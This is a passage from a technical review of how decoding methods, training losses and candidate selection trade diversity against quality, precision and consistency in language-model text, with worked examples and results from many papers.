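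The theorem holds for any target distribution and any model whose logits have a finite gap, but it is informative only if good texts are a tiny share of all possible texts and the temperature is high. For example, if 20 of 10,000 tokens are acceptable at a single step, and a model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over those 20 and 1% evenly over the rest, Z is about 10.8.

| Temperature | Probability of an acceptable token | Ceiling from the theorem |
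|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | above 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | above 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Here the ceiling stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until the temperature passes 1.74. Unacceptable tokens become much more common before then. If every step in a 20-token text were like this one, the text would contain only acceptable tokens 82% of the time at temperature 1 but 0.2% of the time at 1.5.

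Verine and colleagues analyse moderate temperatures in an artificial case. At every step, the target distribution is spread evenly over a small set of acceptable tokens, and the model matches it except at two steps. At one, the model gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at the other it gives a little probability to unacceptable tokens. Raising the temperature reduces the first error but increases the second. Precision falls throughout this temperature range. Recall typically rises and then falls if the vocabulary is much larger than the acceptable set or the model is already close to the target.

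To estimate how sparse good text is in practice, they used a strong Llama model to count the tokens needed to cover most of the probability at the step in each text where the choice of next token was most open. For programming problems, 0.03% of the vocabulary covered 90% of the probability, and 8% covered 99%. For stories, the figures were 3.9% and 25%. The sparsity assumption therefore fits code better than stories, and conversation is probably closer to stories.

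The experiments broadly agree with the analysis. A small model trained to write pairs of two-digit numbers and the remainder when their product is divided by 97 gained recall as the temperature rose and then lost all of it. For larger models writing stories and solving competitive programming problems, recall rose little or not at all before it fell. Lower temperatures raised precision in every setting but one, where it stayed the same. On stories, top-p sampling with p = 0.8 raised precision from 84.8% to 88.6% and cut recall from 8.6% to 3.3%.

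For stories, precision was the share of generated stories close to human ones in a text embedding space, and recall was the share of human stories close to generated ones. Both measures pool stories written for many prompts, so a fluent story that ignored its prompt could still count towards precision.

Verine and colleagues propose training models for recall, then lowering the temperature if more precision is needed. Standard training weights every token in the data equally. Their c-Div loss multiplies a token's weight by q^(1−α), where q is the model's current probability for that token and α (unrelated to precision) is a setting above 1. With α = 1.4, a token at q = 0.01 gets 6.3 times its standard weight, while one at q = 0.9 gets barely more than its standard weight. Training therefore puts more emphasis on tokens to which the model gives low probability. GOLD, an older method, amounts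 to α = 0.5 and puts more emphasis on tokens that already have high probability. The two other proposals are TruncR, which trains only on the texts that are least likely under the model, and λ-PR, which skips tokens whose probability has already passed a threshold.

With the one-billion-parameter OLMo model on stories, standard training gave 81.4% precision and 8.9% recall. GOLD reached 99.3% precision but only 0.2% recall. The λ-PR loss raised recall to 12.6% with practically no drop in precision, while c-Div raised recall less, to 11.9%, and cut precision to 54.2%. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, λ-PR raised recall from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%. These loss functions can therefore produce a better balance between precision and recall, but improving one usually lowers the other.

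The results on code need more care because of how recall was defined. Precision was the share of problems solved in one attempt, and recall was the share solved within 100 attempts minus the share solved in one. Recall therefore rises if a model gets worse at first attempts but solves as many problems within 100. On short maths programs, λ-PR raised OLMo's recall from 36.6% to 48.1%, but first-attempt success fell from 42.0% to 6.4%. Added together, these figures show that the share solved within 100 attempts fell from 78.6% to 54.5%. With c-Div it fell only slightly, to 76.2%. The Llama model improved with c-Div, solving 51.6% within 100 attempts instead of 47.8%.

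### Generating only valid text

Other theoretical work is about whether a generator can avoid all errors and still cover a whole language. In these papers, "consistency" means that the generator produces only valid strings, those that belong to the language. There is no conversation, persona or question for a string to agree with, so none of these results is about consistency in the chatbot sense.

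The setting is a game called language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary and a generator both know an infinite list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language and names its strings one by one, in any order, eventually naming them all. After each string, the generator must name a string from the same language that has not yet appeared. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for every such list.

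However, a generator can succeed while covering very little of a language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language made up of all positive whole numbers. A generator that names only new powers of ten never makes an error, but it covers a vanishing share of the numbers.

A list of candidate languages built from this example shows why a generator might be so cautious. Let language 1 contain the number 1 and all powers of ten, language 2 contain 1, 2 and all powers of ten, and so on, with one more language that contains every positive whole number. If the adversary has named every number up to 1,000 and many powers of ten, the true language may be language 1,000 or the full set. A generator that names 1,001 makes an error if the true language is language 1,000, but one that leaves it out misses part of the language if the true language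 is the full set. Further examples don't remove the problem, because it recurs at a larger number.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that this conflict is general. They draw the examples at random from the true language instead of letting an adversary order them. A generator is consistent if, as the examples accumulate, the probability that it could output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it could output every unseen valid string goes to one. A list of languages is identifiable if some algorithm can always work out the true language from examples alone. For any list that is not identifiable, no generator in a very large class can achieve both consistency and breadth. Most interesting lists are not identifiable.

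The proof is by contradiction. If such a generator's possible outputs matched the true language exactly, one could identify the language by checking strings against them, which is impossible for these lists. The argument requires a procedure for deciding whether the generator could ever output a given string. One exists for every generator that writes one token at a time, including ordinary language models. The conflict also disappears if the generator sees examples labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after initial training may help for this reason, since it shows a model what not to write.

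Breadth in this sense is all or nothing. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead measure the fraction of the language that the generator covers over the whole game. They rank the strings, for example by importance, and take the share of the top n that the generator names before the adversary does. The lower density is the highest level that this share eventually stays above, or arbitrarily close to, as n grows. The original algorithm can have a lower density of zero, but they found one that always succeeds and has a lower density of at least 1/8.

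No generator can guarantee more than 1/2 against an adversary who responds to its moves, because the adversary can always take the highest-ranked remaining string. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, later showed that 1/2 is achievable. If the adversary names only part of the language, with lower density α, the guarantee becomes α/2. Cai and colleagues gave a simpler proof of the 1/2 result and showed that a randomized generator can reach 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, against an adversary who must fix the order of the strings in advance.

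Even a generator that knew the true language from the start could not exceed a density of 1/2, so by this measure, having to become error-free does not reduce breadth. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because density is measured over everything the generator names in an endless game, while Kalavasis and colleagues require its possible outputs to cover every unseen string at once.

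In the example with powers of ten, a simple strategy reaches 1/2. When the adversary names an ordinary number, the generator replies with the smallest number nobody has named yet, and when the adversary names a power of ten, it replies with the smallest power of ten nobody has named yet. If the true language is a small one, it contains only finitely many ordinary numbers, so the generator takes only finitely many risks and names at least about half of the powers of ten. If the true language is the full set, the generator keeps taking risks forever and names at least about half of all numbers.

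All these guarantees are worst-case, meaning they must hold for the least favourable language on the list, and asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. An actual chatbot could do much better or much worse over the finite number of replies its users will see.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives each string a deadline that depends on its rank, and counts the string only if the generator names it in time. For some lists of languages, this rule leaves every generator that eventually stops making errors with a density of zero, however generous the deadlines are. The list with powers of ten is one of them. The adversary can name only powers of ten for a very long time, and a generator that must eventually stop making errors has to stop naming other numbers, whose deadlines then pass.

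Ganju and colleagues proved that a density of 1/2 is possible again if the generator may keep making errors, as long as their share of all outputs shrinks towards zero, and if deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. Suppose the number i is due by turn i². The first 100 numbers are then due by turn 10,000, so the generator can cover them by risking an ordinary number on about 1% of its turns. By turn 1,000,000, that share falls to about 0.1%. If the number i were due by turn 2i, the generator would have to take risks on a fixed share of its turns, and its error rate would not shrink towards zero.

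## Experiments that change the decoding method

Decoding experiments hold the model fixed and change only how it picks the next token, so any difference in the replies comes from the decoding. Older methods widen or narrow the choice of tokens regardless of the context. A wider choice generally produces more varied text that people rate lower. Some newer methods raise the probability of tokens that the context supports. These methods can make answers much more faithful to a supplied text, but researchers have rarely measured how much the answers vary.

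### Quality at equal diversity

Suppose people prefer texts from top-p sampling at p = 0.5 to texts from temperature sampling at a temperature of 1. Top-p may be the better method, or p = 0.5 may just be a more cautious setting. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, avoided this problem by comparing methods at settings that give equally varied text. They wrote the aim of decoding as maximising

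G = Q + λH,

where Q is the average human rating of the texts, H is their entropy given the prompt, and λ is the importance of diversity for the task. Someone who needs a translation has little use for ten versions of it, so λ is close to 0. Open-ended conversation calls for a larger λ.

The researchers had the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 48 prompts of 20 words each by exactly 30 tokens. They tested four decoding methods at five settings each, and each of the 20 configurations produced ten continuations per prompt. Crowdworkers saw five continuations of the same prompt together and labeled each on a scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The researchers turned these labels into more than 38,000 paired ratings, because raters agreed more about which of two texts was better than about how good either one was.

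Quality fell as entropy rose with every method. Sampling from the model's full distribution gave the most varied texts and the worst ratings. Temperature, top-k and top-p sampling were about equally good at equal entropy, except when entropy was low, where top-p did best and temperature sampling did worst. For varied text, the choice among these three methods therefore mattered much less than the parameter values used.

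Individual ratings were noisy, with agreement between raters of only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the same tasks to one group of workers at noon and another at midnight, both groups preferred top-p to the other two methods, so the averages seem more reliable than the single ratings. Raters judged overall quality without recording their reasons, so a low rating could reflect a contradiction of the prompt or another flaw, such as bad grammar.

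In a separate test with 100 sentences, ratings rose with a text's log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. Above about −58, choosing more likely texts reduces both diversity and quality. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt.

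They tried to use this finding with a method that applies temperature to whole texts and discards those above the −58 cut-off. Ordinary temperature sampling adjusts one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose there are only four possible texts. Two begin with A and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and two begin with B and have probabilities of 0.25 each. Ordinary sampling keeps A and B equally likely as the first token at any temperature. A whole-text temperature of 0.5 raises the share of texts that begin with A to 58%, because the most likely single text begins with A.

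The whole-text method did worse than all the others. One likely reason is that it used the same cut-off for every prompt, which threw away almost half of the samples for some prompts. When the researchers compared texts of equal overall probability from different methods, raters clearly preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those sampled from the full distribution. Picking likely tokens at each step therefore improves text in a way that its overall probability doesn't capture, perhaps because one very odd word can ruin an otherwise predictable sentence.

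### BLEU and distinct-n across settings

*An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Transformer Language Models for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Li, 2020) reports a similar sweep on conversations, with automatic scores instead of human raters. The table shows results for a 24-layer model that Li trained first on Chinese Wikipedia and news, then on posts and replies from the social network Weibo. Li calculated Distinct-2 over the pooled replies to 3,200 test posts, counting pairs of Chinese characters rather than pairs of words.

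| Decoding | BLEU (out of 100) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 beams | 3.97 | 24.9% |
| Greedy | 2.32 | 24.7% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 1.15 | 38.1% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 1.22 | 43.8% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 0.75 | 48.7% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.57 | 53.6% |
| Top-k, k = 500 | 0.39 | 67.2% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.93 | 48.5% |

Raising k from 5 to 500 cut BLEU by about two thirds and raised distinct-2 from 38% to 67%. Replies also became about two characters longer, which would normally lower distinct-2, so their wording almost certainly became more varied. The fall in BLEU doesn't necessarily mean the replies became worse. The same pattern appeared on PERSONA-CHAT, where a 12-layer model read the persona before the conversation. Switching from greedy decoding to k = 10 lowered BLEU from 0.61 to 0.24 and raised distinct-2 from 24% to 41%. Li didn't check whether the replies still fitted the persona.

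The two scores don't always move in opposite directions, even in this table. Beam search had a much higher BLEU than greedy decoding and nearly the same distinct-2, though its replies were a third longer, which may have reduced its brevity penalty. Pretraining improved both scores at all eight settings. With greedy decoding, for example, the same 24-layer model without pretraining reached only 1.12 BLEU and 17.8% distinct-2.

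BLEU can also exaggerate how much variety reduces quality. *Informed Sampling for Diversity in Concept-to-Text NLG* (Zhou and Lampouras, 2020) studied a task where the system turns structured data into a sentence, such as one that tells a user about two named restaurants. The data list everything the sentence should mention, so the researchers could count values that were missing, repeated or made up, which is close to measuring faithfulness.

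| | Greedy | Top-p, p = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (out of 1) | 0.654 | 0.488 |
| Different sentences, as a share of all outputs | 31% | 92% |
| Human rating for correct content (out of 100) | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Human rating for fluency (out of 100) | 82.6 | 76.8 |
| Slot errors (missing, repeated or invented values) | 4.1% | 0.8% |

BLEU fell by a quarter, but raters saw almost no loss of content and a moderate loss of fluency. The lower error rate doesn't show that sampling is more accurate than greedy decoding, because Zhou and Lampouras generated ten outputs for every input and gave priority to those with the fewest slot errors. This selection helps only if the outputs differ, and greedy decoding produces the same sentence ten times. It also removed most of the bad candidates, which partly explains why variety did little harm to quality.

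In the same experiment, badly chosen settings sharply lowered BLEU scores. The model gave its top word a probability of about 70% on average, and 42% of the words it generated had a probability close to 100%. Ordinary sampling therefore gave nearly the same sentences as greedy decoding. To get more variety, Zhou and Lampouras sampled with equal probability from the words that top-k or top-p kept. With k = 2, the model took its second choice half the time, even when the first was the only sensible word, and BLEU fell to 0.336. With k = 10, it fell to 0.005. Top-p did better because it keeps only one word when the model is almost certain.

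### The dispute over min-p

In 2024 Minh Nguyen and colleagues proposed a sampling method called min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction p of the top token's. If "Yes" is the most likely first word of a reply, with a probability of 0.45, and p is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.045, so min-p keeps "No" at 0.06 and drops "Sports" at 0.04. The cut-off rises with the top token's probability. They claimed that min-p beats established methods on both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

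Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the human ratings behind Nguyen and colleagues' claim. Participants had rated texts from min-p, top-p and plain temperature sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Nguyen and colleagues had left out the ratings for plain sampling, which were a third of the data. They had also pooled all conditions into one statistical test, including a condition where top-p used p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.

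Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the high-diversity condition, comparing min-p with each of the other two methods on quality and on diversity at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level, but in only one after a strict correction for running 12 tests. Their conclusion that min-p doesn't outperform the other methods is a little too strong, because min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and chance alone would on average produce fewer than one significant result in 12. The ratings fit a small advantage that a study with 53 participants can't establish, but not the large and consistent one that the original paper suggested.

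Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study that had participants read a complete story and used more sensible settings for top-p. In the first study, the software removed unlikely tokens before applying the temperature, so even a temperature of 3 could only flatten the probabilities of the remaining tokens. In the second, it applied the temperature first. Min-p led in two conditions, at temperatures of 2 and 3, but its own quality and diversity scores were higher at lower temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a user who wants the best text therefore has no reason to choose those two conditions.

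They also tested the samplers on grade-school maths problems, with Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They gave each sampler the same number of tries at finding its best setting. Equal tuning matters because the best of 100 noisy scores will usually beat the best of ten, even if two methods are equally good. In one of the original comparisons, min-p had been tried at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. With equal tuning, min-p was about as accurate as the others. When they repeated the sweep with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the others for two of 12 models. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether min-p gives more variety at the same accuracy.

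### Varying only the safe words

A single temperature applies to every token, although some tokens affect consistency much more than others. In the reply "I have two cats and they run the house", the ending could change in many ways without contradicting the speaker's persona, but changing the number of cats would contradict it. A decoder that could distinguish these positions could vary only the words that don't affect consistency.

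Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, built such a decoder for maths problems. One problem asks how much a girl spent on sports gear, and the model's solution reaches the words "So the cleats cost". If the next token is 20, the solution ends with the correct total of 115. If it is 30, the total comes out as 105. They define the sampling risk at a position as

risk(x) = R(x) − average of R(x, v),

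where x is the text so far, v is a next token that sampling might pick, and R is 1 if greedy decoding from that point leads to the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. If greedy decoding succeeds from x but 30% of the sampled tokens lead to a wrong answer, the risk is 0.3.

A small trained classifier predicts risky positions from the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B. The decoder takes the top token at those positions and samples at a high temperature everywhere else. Each method generated 25 solutions per problem at a range of temperatures, and accuracy was plotted against the variety of wording among the correct solutions. The table gives the area under each curve, where higher is better.

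| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Minerva Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Classifier with min-p | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The classifier gave the best curve on all three sets of problems, though it made little difference at temperatures up to 0.5. Min-p did better than top-p but about the same as top-k, which is limited support for min-p. Troshin and colleagues tested only one model, and a different model would need its own classifier. Training the classifier also requires answers that software can check. A persona contains some checkable facts, such as how many cats the person has, but most of what people say in conversation has no correct answer.

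Factual-nucleus sampling uses a simpler rule, based on a token's position in its sentence. A sentence can begin in many ways, but its later words have to agree with what it has already said. The method therefore starts each sentence with an ordinary top-p setting and lowers it token by token:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1)),

where t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is a decay rate below 1 and ω is a minimum. With p = 0.9 and λ = 0.9, the setting falls to 0.59 by the fifth token. At the next sentence it goes back to 0.9.

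Lee, Ping and colleagues introduced this method in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), after measuring how much ordinary sampling harms accuracy. They checked generated texts against Wikipedia, so they measured truth rather than agreement with the prompt. The error rate in the next table is the share of names and other specific entities that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Distinct-4 is computed over ten pooled continuations of the same prompt.

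| Model size (parameters) | Decoding | Entity errors | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 63.7% | 0.90 |
| 126 million | Greedy | 48.6% | 0.03 |
| 1.3 billion | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 |
| 1.3 billion | Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 |
| 530 billion | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 33.3% | 0.90 |
| 530 billion | Greedy | 20.9% | 0.08 |

Greedy decoding made fewer errors than top-p sampling at every model size. Its distinct-4 score was very low, but this is largely due to how the score is defined, because ten identical texts can't score above 0.1. Model size mattered even more than the decoding method. The largest model with top-p sampling made fewer errors than the 1.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding, and its output was far more varied.

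Lee and colleagues report that factual-nucleus sampling improves accuracy while maintaining diversity. In their best result, entity errors for the largest model fell from 33.3% to 14.5%, but they combined the sampling method with extra training on factual text, so this result doesn't show how much the decoding contributed by itself.

### Amplifying the effect of the context

Sampling that favors likely words doesn't help when the most likely word is wrong. For example, a model trained on text from when Argentina had won two football World Cups may answer "Two" even when the prompt contains an article that lists three.

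Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) presented in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model twice at each step, once with the context and once without it. It then favours tokens that the context has made more likely. The new probability of a token is proportional to

p(with context) × [p(with context) / p(without context)]^α,

where α sets the strength of the adjustment and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

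Suppose the persona owns a parrot and the reply so far is "I have a". The table gives invented probabilities for the next word.

| Next word | Without persona | With persona | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parrot | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| cat | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The persona makes "parrot" eight times as likely, so with α = 1 the adjustment multiplies its probability of 0.40 by 8. It multiplies the probability of "dog" by 0.82 and that of "cat" by 0.375, then rescales all three values to add up to 1. Without the adjustment, greedy decoding would pick "dog", as would sampling at a temperature close to zero.

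In this example the reply also becomes more predictable, with entropy falling from 1.46 to 0.59 bits at α = 1. But the adjustment can also raise entropy. Suppose a model begins its reply with "I", as in "I don't know", 80% of the time with the persona and 96% of the time without it. "Yes" and "Two" each have a probability of 10% with the persona and 2% without it. At α = 1, the probability of "I" drops to 40%, "Yes" and "Two" rise to 30% each, and entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.57 bits.

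This happens because the formula closely resembles the mutual-information score that Li and colleagues used in 2015 to get rid of dull replies. When a decoder picks the highest-scoring token, α = 1 has the same effect as a penalty of λ = 0.5 on tokens that are likely without the context. Shi and colleagues note the connection. As with any consistency requirement, variety may rise or fall depending on how dull the model's replies were to begin with.

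Shi and colleagues tested only faithfulness. On summaries of news articles, the method improved all eight models on every measure. For LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, the score from a trained scorer of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of articles. The gains were larger when the text contradicted the model's memory. In one test, researchers had replaced the answer in a passage with another name, which the model was supposed to give. LLaMA did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with α = 1. These questions had one correct answer each and the decoding was greedy, so there was no diversity to lose. The summaries could have varied, but Shi and colleagues didn't measure their diversity.

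### Answers the model already knew

Favouring whatever the context makes more likely can make a right answer less likely. If the model already gives that answer a high probability without the passage, the passage barely raises it, so the adjustment gives it little or no boost and may promote something else. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.90 both with and without the passage, while another phrase from the passage goes from 0.01 to 0.05, then with α = 1 the right answer falls to about 0.76 and the other phrase rises to about 0.21.

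*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports errors of this kind in current models. One passage stated that the United States had won Olympic gold in ice hockey in 1960 and 1980. When asked for the year of a win, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 1960 with ordinary sampling, but with context-aware decoding it replied that the passage didn't provide the answer.

Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One version replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. The other keeps the instruction but contains an unrelated passage. Each token gets the score

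s = ℓ + γ_D(ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E(ℓ − ℓ_E),

where ℓ is its log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D and ℓ_E are its log-probabilities with the altered instruction and the altered passage, and the two γ values set the strengths. Changing the passage typically moved the model's predictions about 22 times as far as changing the instruction. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory. The researchers could therefore amplify it strongly (γ_D = 1) without doing much harm on ordinary passages, and use a lower strength for the passage (γ_E = 0.5).

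They tested six Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Decoding | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Lower temperature | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Lowering the temperature hardly helped, which suggests that most of these errors were the model's most probable answers rather than accidents of sampling. Context-aware decoding gained the most on contradictory passages, but it turned 7.1% of the ordinary answers that sampling had got right into wrong ones, compared with 3.7% for the factorized method. A firmer prompt also helped. Telling the models to follow the passage even if it contradicted their prior knowledge added 3.4 points on one of the contradictory test sets,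 and factorized decoding added another 6.5 points.

Lee, Park and Lim tested their method on short answers and multiple-choice questions, and their main results include no diversity score. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling and requires access to the model's token probabilities. It is progress on faithfulness, but its effect on a chatbot whose replies should also vary is unknown.

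### Reusing the words of the source

Penalties against repetition can cause errors of their own. Contrastive search, an older method, picks the token with the highest value of

(1 − α) × probability − α × similarity to the reply so far,

where the second term uses the model's internal representations to find the earlier token in the reply that is most similar. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, describe a news summary in which this penalty seems to have backfired. The first sentence correctly said that the football club West Ham was discussing a deal for a young player. The second needed the club's name again, but the model wrote that the player had been on trial at Upton Park, which the article didn't support.

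Their own method adds a reward for similarity to the source:

(1 − α − β) × probability − α × similarity to the reply so far + β × similarity to the source.

In the parrot example, suppose "dog" and "parrot" both have a similarity of 0.3 to the reply so far, and their similarity to the persona is 0.5 for "dog" and 0.9 for "parrot". With the α = 0.6 that Chen and colleagues used for contrastive search, "dog" scores 0 and "parrot" scores −0.02, so the reply wrongly uses "dog". With α = β = 0.3, their setting for the new method, "parrot" scores higher, at 0.34 compared with 0.24 for "dog".

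They tested it on news summaries and on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which each reply should draw on a given Wikipedia passage. For the conversations, they measured faithfulness with Q², the question-answering check. Their diversity score multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences.

| Model | Q², contrastive search | Q², with source reward | Relative change in diversity |
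|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 25.4 | 32.1 | −35.0% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 27.5 | 45.1 | −11.2% |
| GPT-J 6B | 14.1 | 23.1 | −3.3% |

All three models became more faithful and less diverse. The larger models lost less diversity, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the method works better with them. However, the 6-billion-parameter model was less faithful with the reward than the smallest model was without it, and three models (two GPT-Neo and one GPT-J) are weak evidence of a trend.

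The diversity score measures only repetition within a text. Both methods always take the highest-scoring token, so their per-context diversity is zero, like that of greedy decoding. This includes the method that Chen and colleagues present as a way to reconcile faithfulness and diversity.

### One setting or a whole curve

The summaries provide better evidence than the conversations, because Chen and colleagues also tried contrastive search at several strengths. When they lowered its repetition penalty from α = 0.6 to 0 with the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, diversity fell from 94.2 to 83.6, while faithfulness rose only from 40.8 to 42.5. The new method reached a faithfulness of 52.0 with a diversity of 93.2. No setting of contrastive search that they tried came close to that combination, so the source reward improved the trade-off itself rather than just exchanging diversity for faithfulness.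 In a human comparison of 60 articles, the new method's summaries also received more than twice as many votes for faithfulness as those from contrastive search.

The conversation experiment used only one setting per method. The smallest model gained 26% in faithfulness and lost 35% in diversity, but another setting of contrastive search might have produced a similar trade-off. Zhang and colleagues would test both methods at a range of settings and compare them where diversity is equal. Lee, Park and Lim did test a range of strengths, up to twice the ones they had chosen, on contradictory and ordinary passages. For every strength of the four older methods they tested, some strength of factorized decoding did better on both kinds of passage. This is good evidence that factorized decoding improves the trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy, but the comparison does not include diversity.

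A trade-off curve measured on one model may not hold for another. In the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, top-p sampling was only about half as faithful as greedy decoding with both GPT-Neo models, as one would expect from a trade-off. With GPT-J, top-p was more faithful, scoring 13.2 against 7.1 for greedy decoding. Results also depend on the range of settings tested. A comparison at temperatures of 2 and 3 can favour a sampler that is unnecessary at a temperature of 1, and the theorem by Verine and colleagues limits precision only at high temperatures.

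None of these experiments measured both how often replies contradicted a persona and how much their meaning varied. Context-aware decoding would suit such a test because its formula can raise or lower diversity. Researchers could give a model a few hundred personas, raise α in steps from 0, and sample ten replies to each question at every step. They would then check each reply against the persona and count the distinct meanings among the ten. If the model's replies were dull to begin with, consistency and diversity might well both improve at first, and the trade-off would begin only once α was high enough for diversity to fall.

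## Experiments that choose among several candidate replies

Candidate selection adds a step after decoding without changing the decoding method. The system generates several replies to the same context, scores each one and sends the user the highest-scoring reply. Researchers often call this best-of-n, where n is the number of candidates. If the score measures consistency, the chosen replies are usually more consistent than the average candidate. The effect on diversity is harder to predict, because the candidates may vary much more, or much less, than the replies users see.

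### Why the pool has to vary

Selection can only return a reply that the model has generated, so it has no effect when all the candidates are identical. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) encountered this problem in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, a study of watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-written. One standard watermark makes a model give the same reply whenever it gets the same prompt with the same random seed, and they had to add randomness to the watermark before selection could work.

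Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, measured how often a pool of candidate replies contains a usable one. They built yes/no questions from labelled sentence pairs in NLI data. For the contradictory pair "yeah i'm in North Carolina" and "I'm in South Carolina", they treated the first sentence as something the chatbot had just said and turned the second into the question "Aren't you in South Carolina?", which the chatbot should answer no. Pairs labelled as entailments gave questions that need a yes. They used a trained classifier to sort the replies into yes and no because some replies are indirect.

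They reported two figures for each pool of ten candidates. Certainty is the share of questions for which at least one candidate doesn't contradict the earlier remark. Variety is the average share of non-contradicting candidates across those questions. Despite its name, Variety doesn't measure diversity, since ten copies of "No, I'm in North Carolina" would score a perfect 1. A measure proposed in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* would capture diversity, because it counts differences in meaning, but only among outputs that pass a quality threshold.

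The table gives results for the largest version of the chatbot Blender, with three billion parameters, on the questions that should be answered "no". Diverse beam search is a version of beam search that penalises partial replies for resembling each other. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all candidates that don't contradict the earlier remark.

| Source of the ten candidates | Certainty | Variety | Non-contradictory share of all candidates |
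|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.768 | 0.737 | 0.57 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.981 | 0.478 | 0.47 |
| Top-p sampling | 0.994 | 0.462 | 0.46 |

A candidate picked at random was more likely to be consistent if it came from beam search than from top-p sampling. But a perfect filter would find a consistent reply to 99% of the questions with top-p sampling and only 77% with beam search, because the beam search candidates for a question tended to be all consistent or all inconsistent. If each had independently had a 57% chance of being consistent, all ten would have contradicted the earlier remark on fewer than one in a thousand questions, instead of almost one in four.

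Real filters choose better than a random pick but worse than a perfect one. *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of pools written by several models, calls the gap in quality between the best and the average candidate "exploitable diversity". In the figures for Blender, this gap is 0.20 for beam search and 0.53 for top-p sampling. Top-p sampling is therefore better than beam search only if the filter captures more than about a third of the gap.

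With the smallest DialoGPT model, raising the number of beams from 10 to 40 increased Certainty on these questions from 0.917 to 1, but lowered Variety from 0.669 to 0.58. Sato and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, which changes the model itself, and found that it improved on beam search by both measures. All these figures come from questions with essentially two possible answers. An open question such as "What do you do at weekends?" allows many more consistent replies, so we can't infer from these figures how often a pool would fail in ordinary conversation.

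Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared three ways to get a pool of candidates: sampling them, asking the model for all of them in one pass, and asking for them one at a time while showing the model the earlier ones. The last two gave more varied candidates than sampling, with about the same quality.

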